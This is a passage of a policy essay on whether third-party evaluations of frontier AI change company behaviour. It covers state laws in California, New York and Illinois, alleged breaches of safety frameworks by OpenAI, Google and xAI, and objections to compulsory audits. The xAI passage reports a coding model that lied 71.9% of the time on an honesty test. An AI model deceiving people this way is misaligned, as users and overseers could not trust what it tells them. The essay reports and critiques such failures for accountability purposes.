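Even an accurate evaluation may change nothing. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers identified 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about possible safety hazards that they could trace to a particular model or developer. They classed 179 of the 211 as significant risks.

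For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a definite measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding.

Companies may have addressed some of the 86% of risks for which the study found no documented response, either by fixing a problem quietly or by announcing a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra describes a change that OpenAI made after a warning, but a change that only the evaluator described would not meet the study's standard. If the documented responses are real, the true response rate could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. Readers usually have to rely on a company's own account of whether it fixed a particular problem.

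The researchers found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. In Gujarat, the regulator already punished the worst polluters, so an accurate report could lead it to cut off a factory's electricity. Better AI evaluations may change developers' conduct less if a bad result has no comparable consequence.

### What three state laws make checkable

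California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make some voluntary self-reports mandatory. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) give the main dates and duties.

| Law | In force from | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers, avoid false statements about catastrophic risks |
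| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, makes a company's promises easier to check. Anyone can compare the company's framework with its later system cards, as critics did when OpenAI's cards omitted the risk tiers it had promised. Its whistleblower protection gives the state a second source of information on matters that no public document covers. If employees trust that protection, their silence should also be a little more informative. Liability for false statements gives companies a reason to be careful, but someone still has to discover the false statements.

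New York's law will make accounts of incidents easier to check. Companies must report within 72 hours, which leaves little time to polish the report, and officials can later compare it with the company's fuller account. Early reports will contain honest mistakes, so a discrepancy would justify questions but would not prove deceit.

Illinois goes furthest, because an auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company ran the tests it says it ran, which nobody can do by comparing public documents. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have the same incentives as those in Gujarat's old system, and the audits will deserve less trust unless somebody rechecks a sample.

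The European Union's code of practice already requires companies that sign it to undergo independent evaluations, if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

### Alleged breaches

Critics have accused several companies of breaking their own frameworks. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the cases collected by The Midas Project, which also criticised OpenAI over its missing risk tiers.

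In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had placed in its "High" category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently for long periods. It acknowledged having no robust way to measure that ability.

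The same month, Google released an update to its "Deep Think" mode that more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on a reasoning test. Google said its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied and that additional evaluations had confirmed the update was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that the update had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, users had access to a new frontier model for a week while Google cited tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

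The case against xAI is the clearest, although it dates from August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The company's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

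These accounts come from a campaign group, and no court or regulator has settled the disputes they describe. Gallagher reports no penalties. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The laws may not last, since the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws.

A company can also obey the law by promising less. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Gallagher considers this framework much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. An auditor could truthfully certify that Anthropic had followed the thinner document.

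Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the voluntary policy, said its original rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But the people making those judgements had the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, except that they were employees of the company.

### Objections to compulsory audits

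The cost of an audit is a serious objection for small companies, but a weaker one for the developers covered by New York's law, which have annual revenues above $500 million. Even an audit costing ten times the estimate for a small defence contractor's certification would take about 1.2% of the smallest covered developer's annual revenue. Delay could cost more than the audit itself if a company had to hold back a model while it waited for an auditor. A yearly audit of the company's procedures, as in Illinois, need not delay every release.

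Companies also have good reasons to keep details of dangerous tests secret, but an auditor can read confidential material without publishing it. METR has reviewed an unredacted version of a company's safety document and said publicly whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they no longer depend only on the company's.

A related worry is **security**, because each extra person with access to a model's weights or defences adds to the risk of a leak. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. Companies already accept similar arrangements with financial auditors and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. These precautions reduce the risk but do not remove it. The paper acknowledges that its two highest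 levels of assurance are not yet feasible. The top level would let auditors rule out serious deception by a company.

The **shortage of auditors** is harder to address. The proposal estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The Pentagon's experience shows that a government may suspend a requirement if there are too few assessors. Illinois has delayed its audits until 2028, which leaves time to train people, and its law covers only large developers. The proposal's contributors think broad coverage at the lower levels of assurance is probably achievable, but only by drawing on a wider pool of talent. If the profession is small, it would still be difficult to assign auditors at random or find an independent team to recheck their work.

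More auditors would not help if the standards were too weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave companies' published frameworks a median score of 18%. A framework that combined the best performance on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve greatly by copying one another. Gallagher recommends an arrangement like the one for American accounting, where a federal regulator oversees an independent body that writes the rules. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to set the best standards. That is a good reason not to write detailed tests into a statute, but an expert body could revise its standards as the technology changed, without leaving each company to write its own.
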